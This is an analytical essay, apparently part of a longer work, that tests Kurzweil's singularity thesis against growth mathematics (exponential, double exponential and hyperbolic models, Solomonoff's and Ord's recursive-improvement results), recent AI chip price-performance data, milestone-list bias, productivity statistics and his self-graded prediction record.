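Kurzweil often describes exponential growth as slow and almost unnoticeable until it passes "the knee of the curve", after which it becomes explosive. A short blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), objects that exponential curves do not have knees. The reason is a line of algebra:

e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt)

Moving along an exponential curve has the same effect as multiplying its height by a constant, which you can undo by relabelling the vertical axis. If something doubles every year, its line on a chart from 2000 to 2020 looks flat until about 2016 and then shoots up. On a chart that runs to 2030, 2016 is in the flat part and the bend comes in about 2026. The bend always appears a few doublings before the right-hand edge, so on any chart that ends at the present, it appears to have happened recently.

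The writer Kevin Kelly built a larger objection on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of his online book in progress, The Technium. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the progress of his time in 1800, Kelly says, the singularity would have seemed to be happening then. Kelly calls it "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively". He reproduces charts by Philip Winston in which a curve appears to go vertical in thirty years' time. When Winston extends the curve by another ten years, the part that had looked vertical is nearly flat, and a new part at the end looks vertical.

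An S-curve does have something like a knee, at the point where it begins to fall below the exponential it had been following. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis suggests placing Kurzweil's knee there. This gives the knee a definite date, but Modis estimates that only about tenfold growth remains after it, which counts against Kurzweil's thesis.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted most of Kelly's mathematics. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event", and said he had never meant a point of infinity. He compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, where density is large but finite. But he insisted that smooth growth is still explosive once it reaches levels that transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000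 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed how people lived.

I think this is a good answer, but it shifts the argument away from the curve. The size of the human population makes 80 million nodes different from 80,000, and that has nothing to do with how fast the network grows. Similarly, 10¹⁶ calculations per second matters to Kurzweil because he thinks a human brain does about that many. Franklin could have drawn a steep curve in 1800, but no machine of his day was near such a threshold. So Kelly is right that acceleration does not identify a date, and Kurzweil can reply that a threshold does.

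A threshold does not need acceleration, though. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. The machines start far below us, where we are bad at noticing differences between them. They then cross the narrow human range and keep going, which looks to us like a sudden jump.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

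Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress also depends on which year's rate of progress is used as the unit. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. Suppose the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year. If every decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240. The total is 20,460.

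That total is too high, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from t = 0 to t = 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

Kurzweil probably used the first method, which explains his larger number more simply than a further increase in the acceleration would. His other figures also fit closing rates better than integration. He says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. Closing rates give exactly 100 years of progress in that time, with 20 from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from the next five years, while integration gives only 67. For the twentieth century, closing rates give 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the figure he settled on by 2005, while integration gives about 14.

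The bigger difficulty is that the calculation gives the same result for any century on the curve, so it doesn't show that the twenty-first is special. Someone in 1900, using that year's rate as the unit, would also have expected 14,800 years of progress over the next century, 1,024 times as much as in the previous one.

*Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book that criticises Kurzweil's vision of the future, takes him to be saying that progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, "and so on", and argues that this soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and the series would end in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5 calendar years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. The second interval is about half the first, but later ones shrink more slowly. Their total grows without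 limit, so the series has no end date.

Estimates of the twenty-first century's progress also depend heavily on how progress is measured. Kurzweil's estimate of 14,800 years of progress at the rate of 2000 counts paradigm shifts, whose rate he says doubles every ten years. In his fitted formula for computing, the growth rate doubles every 57 years. If we measure progress by doublings of computing per dollar, the century contains about 196 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The first estimate is 75 times as large.

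### Growth that does reach infinity

For W to become infinite at a finite date, growth has to feed on itself more strongly than in either of Kurzweil's models. The standard case is

dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1

If a = 2 and W starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and W is infinite after one unit. This is hyperbolic growth. Any value of a above 1 makes W infinite in a finite time, though with a = 1.001 it takes 1,000 units.

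Between this and the plain exponential there is a narrow gap, and Kurzweil's preferred equation is in it:

dW/dt = W ln W

In this equation, the logarithm of W grows at a rate equal to itself, so it grows exponentially and W grows double exponentially. When n is large, the nth doubling takes time roughly proportional to 1/n. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. W therefore eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite.

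| Growth law | Kind of growth | How long the nth doubling takes, in proportion | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | exponential | constant | No |
| dW/dt = W ln W | double exponential | about 1/n | No |
| dW/dt = W (ln W)² | faster than double exponential | about 1/n² | Yes |
| dW/dt = W² | hyperbolic | 1/2ⁿ | Yes |

Kurzweil argued for W log W in a 2003 written exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had published equations for a true mathematical singularity. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Kurzweil thought he could already see double exponential growth in the long-run data, and he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

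In the 2005 appendix he adds a reason for the logarithm, which is that knowledge behaves like a network. Each of the n users of a network gains from its size, but less and less as it grows. If the internet doubles, it becomes more valuable to Kurzweil, but not twice as valuable. He estimates the gain to each user as log n, and the value of the whole as n log n. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed n², and Kurzweil thought this overstated. A lot hangs on that judgement, because with Metcalfe's n² the growth law would be dW/dt = W² and the model would reach infinity. (The appendix actually uses W + W ln W and prints the solution as exp(e^t), which is too large by a factor of e if W starts at 1. The kind of growth is the same.)

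The argument that a finite world rules out infinite knowledge is weaker than it looks, because a finite world cannot support endless double exponential growth either, and Kurzweil does not reject his own equation on that ground. Sandberg similarly criticizes economists for tending to choose equations that exclude explosive growth because they regard infinite knowledge in finite time as impossible. He replies that a model does not have to hold forever. A hyperbola may fit well for a long time and then fail, and the date at which it would become infinite shows that growth must follow a different pattern before then.

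World population is an example. Sandberg sets out a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. Output per person stays at subsistence, so the population grows as far as technology allows. The growth rate is then proportional to the population L, which gives dL/dt proportional to L², the hyperbolic case. The real population followed such a curve for a very long time and left it in the 1970s, although resources had not run out. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) attributes the departure mostly to falling fertility, and notes that a change of regime looked inevitable "long before 2026", the date the old trend had pointed to.

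A chart that Kelly and Kurzweil argued about is also hyperbolic. It shows major events in biological and technical evolution, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line on such a chart means that the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time remaining before an end date, which is whatever date the chart's maker has used as zero. Kelly read the line as exponential growth. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended it to the present, which made the singularity appear to be happening now. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart was meant only to show that there had been acceleration.

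The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev has since looked for the end date that fits the events best. Korotayev, in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports that Kurzweil's series follows an extremely simple function, "not known to Kurzweil himself", with a mathematical singularity at about 2029. The fitted equation appears in slides by Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*:

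y = 2.054/x^1.003

Here x is the number of years before 2029 and y is the number of major transitions per year. The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.9989, although the person who chose the events was looking for acceleration. Taken literally, the equation gives about two transitions every three years in 2026 and two a year in 2028. These would have to be comparable in importance to the events on the list, which runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, so it is hard to believe that the formula still applies.

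### Solomonoff's four years

These equations describe knowledge or population as a whole. A more specific way to reach infinity is to let machines do the research that makes machines faster. In Chalmers's example of such machines, each doubling of speed halves the time that the next one takes, so the intervals, in years, add up to a finite total:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After each doubling, the time left in the first four years equals the length of that doubling, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the early AI researchers.

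Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually wrote something more careful. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The community grows as people spend money on artificial scientists at a rate R, and the improvement of computers speeds up as the community grows:

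dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

He chose A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, the rate he took to be normal. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x in terms of c, and then

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is again hyperbolic. With R = 1, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years, with R = 0.1 after 11.11 years, and with R = 0.01 after 21.51 years. Direct integration gives slightly shorter times. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays this point by only about 17 years, because the machines soon contribute far more to progress than the budget does.

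Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations produced. He wrote that in science such results usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. That had happened so far only because new technologies kept appearing, and for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of his middle case.

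Moravec later showed that computers need not improve exponentially for the argument to work. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the second generation takes 1/4 as long as the first, the third takes 1/9 as long, and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 1.64 times the length of the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, so there is no end date.

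### Ord's result: the length of a round

Technology improves in rounds, because engineers must finish designing a chip or training an AI model before it can help with the next one. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately begins to produce further gains. In a paper of August 2026, Ord examines what happens to the mathematical singularity when growth is modelled in rounds instead.

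He calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes the same time, a mathematical singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are. Only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. The same holds if generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum. For example, the rule dA/dt = A² gives a hyperbola in continuous time, but only double exponential growth when each round takes a year.

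Ord then lets the generation time shrink, and proves that capability A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total, so that A passes every level if there are enough rounds.

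The first condition is harder to meet. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total is infinite. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, since they add up to 1. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding 1 in every round is enough, as is adding 1/n in the nth round. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

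Two of Ord's examples show how odd the result is. In the first process, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes a time 1/n. In the second, the nth round only adds 1/n to A, but takes a very slightly shorter time, 1/n^1.01. Only the second process has a mathematical singularity. Yet if both start at 1, then after four rounds, which take about two units of time, A has 620 digits in the first process and is about 3 in the second. The first would be much more dangerous to live through.

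Solomonoff's four-year example meets Ord's conditions, because the generation time itself halves. Vinge's scenario might meet them too. In his 1993 talk, he expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", but he did not say how fast the times would have to shrink. Kurzweil's evidence does not show whether generation times are shrinking, because it concerns doubling times. A doubling time can fall towards zero while each generation takes as long as ever, if each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last.

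Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. He thinks replacing the current method of printing chips would take decades, and improving the main training of an AI model takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. If generation time falls to some minimum while each round still improves A by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then becomes a faster exponential, until A nears a ceiling and levels off.

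He also warns that rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming. If A grew by 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the early growth looks like the start of a hyperbola. Whether a process reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot show whether it will without strong assumptions about the formula.

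One sort of infinity could really happen, but it would not matter much. If engineers measure a system by the average time between its mistakes, that number becomes infinite when the mistakes stop, while the system's reliability only reaches 100%. Ord thinks something similar applies to the research organisation METR's "time horizon", which measures AI systems by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be unable to do other things that people can.

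### Too fast to follow

As Ord points out, growth can still be fast and dangerous without a discontinuity. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, with no mathematical singularity and no acceleration beyond what it already had, but each calendar year would bring a decade of progress. Laws, safety research and public debate would still move at the old speed.

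Kurzweil's thesis depends on this kind of discontinuity. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, so that a year would be like a millennium to them. They would use the time to improve themselves, and at a million times human speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. Solomonoff had tried to picture something milder, asking his readers to suppose that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, nuclear power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers had all arrived in a single year. Any one of these might take a person years to understand.

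Kurzweil's rule that progress doubles every decade leads to much the same picture, at about the date he chose. In 2045 the rate of progress would be about 23 times that of 2000. By his count, the whole twentieth century contained 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, so every year from 2045 on would bring more change than that century did. He doesn't derive 2045 this way, but it is a more natural reason for the date than a billion human races' worth of computing. However, the result depends on counting paradigm shifts. If people instead have to adapt to each doubling of computing power, his fitted formula puts the pace in 2045 at only 1.7 times that of 2000, and most people could probably keep up with that.

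Whether there is a discontinuity also depends on the observer. Kelly thinks people living through a transition of this kind cannot perceive it, and imagines a caveman trying to persuade his friends round the fire that they have just started talking. If Kurzweil is right that people who merge with their machines will keep up, only those who declined to merge, or merged late, would experience a discontinuity.

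The philosopher Thorstad describes the claim as one about a turning point after which humanity's future depends mostly on its dealings with artificial agents, with no mention of speed. Such a turning point requires machines capable enough to decide what happens to us, and in principle linear growth could make them that capable.

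## Has technology accelerated as Kurzweil's law says?

Kurzweil meant the law of accelerating returns to cover every evolutionary process, but he has far better data for computing than for anything else. If the law fails in computing, it is unlikely to hold for cars or medicine.

### The 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is his plot of 49 calculators and computers, in which the doubling time of computing per dollar fell from three years to two, and then to one by 2001. He also noted that the industry took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second per $1,000, and was now adding another million every day.

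According to the formula Kurzweil fitted to the plot, $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds in 1900, or a bit less than one a day. In 2000 it bought about 2.5 billion every second. The formula gives average doubling times of 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966, close to the three and two years that he read off the plot. But it doesn't reach annual doubling until 2015, 14 years after he announced it in 2001.

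The formula also predicts how much computing power $1,000 should buy today. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, in about 2023. By 2026 the formula gives 10¹⁷, with a doubling time of ten and a half months.

### Steady acceleration, or one change of pace?

The twentieth-century speed-up was real. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) looked for it in a separate historical database. They used six series, tracking raw performance and performance per dollar for the storage, transmission and processing of information. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only machines that beat everything before them, and fitted a curve whose doubling time could grow, shrink or stay constant, as it does in a plain exponential. In all six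 series the doubling time shrank, and the departure from a plain exponential was statistically significant.

That result supports Kurzweil against the view that computing merely followed Moore's law all along, but it does not single out his double exponential. Nagy and colleagues compared that curve with a hyperbola and with two plain exponentials joined at a break, scoring each on closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five series out of six, and the double exponential came third in "a very close race". The differences were too small to establish which curve was best, and the dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were too uncertain to use.

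The curves are nearly the same over the period with data but differ greatly afterwards. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, had found one major break around the Second World War. If computing sped up once, when electronics replaced mechanical parts, and then kept its new pace, the long record would still show shrinking doubling times, but there would be no reason to expect them to keep shrinking. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this reading because the trend could break again. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, so data from the two decades since then offer a fresh test.

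### What $1,000 buys now

Comparing the formula with today's chips requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Computers store a number in a fixed number of bits, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places, so that chips of different ages can be compared. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which most AI now runs.) Neural networks can work with much less precision, so chip designers have added 16-, 8- and even 4-bit formats, and speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves.

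Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, allows for this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. It estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, or at most 9 × 10¹³ in 16-bit. Kurzweil's formula gives 10¹⁷, which is about 300 times the 4-bit figure and more than 1,000 times the 16-bit figure. Even these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets and leave out the price of the server around the chip.

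From 2000 on, Kurzweil's figures assume the simple calculations that a neural network performs at each connection, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than calculations on an ordinary processor. Applying this allowance in full cuts the shortfall to between 3 and 11 times. But AI chips are designed for neural-network arithmetic, so their prices already include most of the saving, and the full allowance would count it twice. Two smaller corrections roughly cancel out. A dollar in 2000 bought nearly twice as much as one in 2025, which helps Kurzweil's case. Chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while a neural connection needs both for a single calculation, which hurts his case.

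The formula implies that the hardware of late 2025 should have arrived in about 2016, measured in 16-bit operations, or 2018, measured in 4-bit operations. The delay will grow, because hardware is improving more slowly than the formula requires. At the rate Epoch AI measures, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2037 with 16-bit arithmetic and 2034 with 4-bit, rather than in 2023 as the formula implies. AI companies haven't had to wait for this, because they spend billions of dollars on chips.

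### Doubling times have stopped shrinking

The growth rate is harder to dispute than the definition of a calculation. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar across all the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 rose by about 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). An earlier Epoch AI study found doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.46 years for GPUs in general.

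In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues studied the data-centre chips that NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, released between 2007 and 2025. The chips' raw speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than raw speed.

| Performance per dollar | Source | Doubling time |
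|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to the 49 machines, value for 2026 | Kurzweil | 10.5 months |
| AI chips sold 2023–2025, bit-operations | Epoch AI | 1.7 years |
| NVIDIA data-centre chips 2007–2025, 16-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.0 years |
| The same chips, 32-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.5 years |
| Those with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 14.4 years |

So the second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, did not continue. Kurzweil reported a doubling time of about two years for 1950 to 1966. Even the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book is slightly shorter than the shortest in Epoch's range.

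Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times as much computation, or 37 times as much per dollar. Kurzweil's formula rises nearly 800-fold over the same nine years. If each 4-bit operation on the new chip counts as equal to a 16-bit operation on the old one, the gain in computation per dollar is still only about 150-fold.

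In the most recent figures, performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. This looks more like the usual jump when a new generation arrives than the lasting change of pace a defender of Kurzweil could see in it.

Kurzweil's model can also be tested against spending, because it makes the growth rate proportional to the money spent on computing. Epoch AI's table shows quarterly spending on AI chips rising from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, in constant dollars. If all spending on computing had grown like this, the doubling time under the model would have fallen to a sixteenth of its earlier length. The test is rough, because AI chips are only part of the total and today's money pays for designs that will appear years from now. Still, extra spending raises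 the growth rate much less than the model assumes, perhaps because each further advance takes more research.

The way chips have improved also raises doubts about future gains. In 2016 NVIDIA built 16-bit arithmetic into its chips, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Together these raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. Each move to lower precision brought another gain, but precision is already down to 4 bits and can't be halved many more times. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 64-bit speed, which some scientists need, peaked on NVIDIA's best chips in 2022 and has since fallen because the company gives the space to AI. Memory has also lagged, and the amount a dollar buys has grown by only about 9% a year.

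Kurzweil still deserves some credit for predicting that when one way of speeding up computers ran out, engineers would find another. When progress in ordinary processors slowed, they turned to GPUs and specialised circuits. But he expected a sixth paradigm of three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and GPUs and specialised chips are still integrated circuits, the technology of his fifth paradigm.

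### Other information technologies

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Rieber and a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked this against data to about 2013 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip takes each second, had stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The capacity of computers' main working memory had quadrupled every three years, but it doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard disks got cheaper for about thirty years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011, and prices were fairly flat for some time afterwards.

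Kurzweil knew about clock speeds, so he can't have meant "every aspect" literally. Rieber suggests that he uses "exponential" loosely, and that this explains a quarrel with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi. Tuomi had argued that the trends were not strictly exponential. Kurzweil thought he meant they were linear, and answered by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter of a MIPS (million instructions per second) and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran at 1,000 MIPS. That progress is certainly not linear. But if "several" means three to five, and he bought the second machine in about 2003, computing power per dollar doubled about every nineteen months, not every year.

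The evidence better supports his belief that the overall course of a technology is predictable. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which costs fall as the total amount produced rises. They found that progress can be forecast, with larger errors further ahead, and that the two laws predict it almost equally well because production has also tended to grow exponentially. But if rising production is what makes costs fall, the trend would slow if customers stopped buying more.

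### From the first cells to the computer

The evidence from computing covers about a century. Kurzweil bases his claim that acceleration goes back billions of years on the chart of milestones that he and Kelly argued about. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, and the points fall close to a straight line. To answer the charge that he had picked events to fit his argument, Kurzweil made another version from fifteen lists by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got much the same line.

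But a list that favours recent events will produce that line even if nothing has accelerated. Imagine a world in which one important thing has happened every ten years, without fail, for the past 100,000 years. A chronicler who remembers recent events better than ancient ones draws up this list:

| Event | Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90,000 |
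| B | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 900 |
| D | 100 | 90 |
| E | 10 | |

The pace of events never changed, but the chronicler left out 8,999 important events between A and B and only eight between D and E. Each gap in his list is therefore a tenth of the one before, which makes progress seem to be speeding up enormously. On logarithmic axes, the points from A to D form a straight line because each step moves the same distance across and the same distance down.

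The chart's axes also help straighten the line. An event that happened 1,000 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 1,000 years, because the next event must also be in the past, so every point lies on or below a diagonal. If the gaps are anywhere between half and nine-tenths of the event's age, the points' heights relative to the diagonal differ by less than a factor of two, which hardly shows on a chart that spans ten powers of ten. Averaging the fifteen lists removes their compilers' individual quirks but not their shared bias toward recent events, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and had the same reasons to know more about the steam engine than about the Middle Stone Age.

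Technology surely has accelerated over the very long run, and none of this proves otherwise. Toolmakers made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years, so the slow early pace isn't just an effect of forgetting old inventions. World population, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, also grew faster and faster until the 1970s. But the chart can't establish how regular the acceleration was, or whether it is still going on.

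Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, had collected lists of milestones, and Kurzweil used his data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that natural growth processes that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, and that the milestones may follow one too. In that case the rate of change is near its peak, and the baby boomers will have seen more change than anyone before or after them. He also calculates that if the growth were exponential, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. Writing in 2012, he thought such events were already overdue. The year 2025 has passed, and even an AI enthusiast would struggle to name a dozen events from it as important as nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure.

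Some of Modis's other evidence was weaker. He thought the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but it has more than doubled since. The general argument from S-curves also has a gap, because Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. He and Modis disagree about whether a new S-curve always comes after the last, and we can't settle that by fitting a curve to past data.

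Korotayev's hyperbolic formula for Kurzweil's milestones becomes infinite in about 2029. He made a similar fit to a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently, and got 2027. He thinks the date is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow, than a technological takeoff.

Bias towards recent events would produce a similar agreement between the two dates. The chronicler's list above points to an "end date" of today, whatever day it is, so lists that people drew up around 2000 should point to a date not long after 2000. The years since then also pose a problem for Korotayev's formula. It gives a total of about three major transitions for the twentieth century, and between four and five from 2000 to the end of 2025. Someone could nominate the smartphone, gene editing and large language models, but others could call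 them all later stages of the computer and the discovery of DNA. For 2025 alone, the formula gives less than one transition, while Modis's exponential gives more than the whole twentieth century had. People who start from much the same milestones can therefore reach very different forecasts.

### Outside computing

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), argued that people whose lives revolve around computers had seen astonishing progress, but that outside that sector the pace had "slowed to a crawl". His copy of *The Singularity Is Near* had taken six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, and he thought this was typical. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly. Biotechnology had produced nothing in decades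 to match penicillin or the Pill. Nanotechnology in the original sense, building things atom by atom, had no visible products, though chipmakers had begun to use the word for ordinary electronics with very small parts.

A reader pointed out that publishing contracts, not ships, caused the delay, and readers can now download the book in seconds. The messenger-RNA vaccines and the new obesity drugs could also go on a list of great medical advances. But the complaint about cars is still reasonable. Quiggin notes that believers in the singularity tend to dismiss such cases, arguing that slow cars won't matter once we can transmit our minds at the speed of light. This reply to evidence against the singularity assumes that the singularity will happen.

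Productivity statistics are the broadest check. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth revived for a time between those periods as firms adopted computers and the internet, and since 2019 it has been roughly 2% a year, a rate at which output per hour doubles in 35 years. These statistics undercount free services and improvements in quality, so Kurzweil can fairly say that they miss part of what computing has done, but they would have to miss nearly all of it to be consistent with a general acceleration like the one he describes.

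Quiggin took only one part of Kurzweil's case seriously, Moore's law, and he asked what a thousandfold increase in computing power over twenty years would do to the economy. Computers might keep doing much the same things, only faster and at almost no cost, in which case computing would add less and less to economic growth. Or they might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each activity would then improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where he estimated that productivity grew by 4 or 5% a year for decades and then, from about 1990, by 70% a year wherever the signal could be digitised. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, though it would not quite be Kurzweil's singularity.

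The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same as before. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy. With an elasticity of one half, they buy about 1.4 times as much, and their spending falls by nearly 30%. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

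Quiggin suggested one reason why it might stay there. Some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement, so even a huge fall in the price of computing brings only modest benefits. (He called these problems "polynomial", and a reader corrected him because polynomial problems are much easier, but the mistake doesn't affect his economic point.) He was unconvinced that the singularity was near but would not rule out a burst of very rapid growth, and he thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

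Quiggin saw no need to change much when he republished the piece in *Singularity review repost* (2012). He put it up again in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), and remarked that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the claims people were now making about AI. His subtitle compared superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always twenty years away. The comparison looks too dismissive, given how far AI has come since 2005, but his economic question is a good one.

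Quiggin returned to the subject in November with *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough, as its price collapses, to bring in the revenue that owners of big data centres expect. If superintelligent agents arrive, he says, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely untouched, and investors will lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present but says nobody can tell for sure.

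Epoch's figures for chip sales show that performance per dollar rose 2.5 times between early 2023 and late 2025, while quarterly spending rose about sixteenfold, so buyers bought some forty times as much computing power. If lower prices alone caused that increase, the elasticity would be about 4, far above the knife-edge, which would favour the other outcome. But AI also became much more useful in those years, and companies bought chips for customers they hoped to have later.

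## How have his dated predictions fared?

In March 2026 RIA Novosti reported that Kurzweil puts the accuracy of his predictions at 86%. The figure matches one from his own review in October 2010. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The 127 predictions in the first two groups make up 86% of the total.

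The figure covers predictions from one book for one target year, and Kurzweil graded them himself. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He judged that 78% had come true on time.

Kurzweil's reputation depends partly on how accurate his predictions have been. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argued that all his enterprises depend on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training in exponential technologies.

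### What other people's marks look like

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online. He picked ten of the 2009 predictions at random and judged five to be more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then split the whole list into 172 statements and asked other people to judge them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results.

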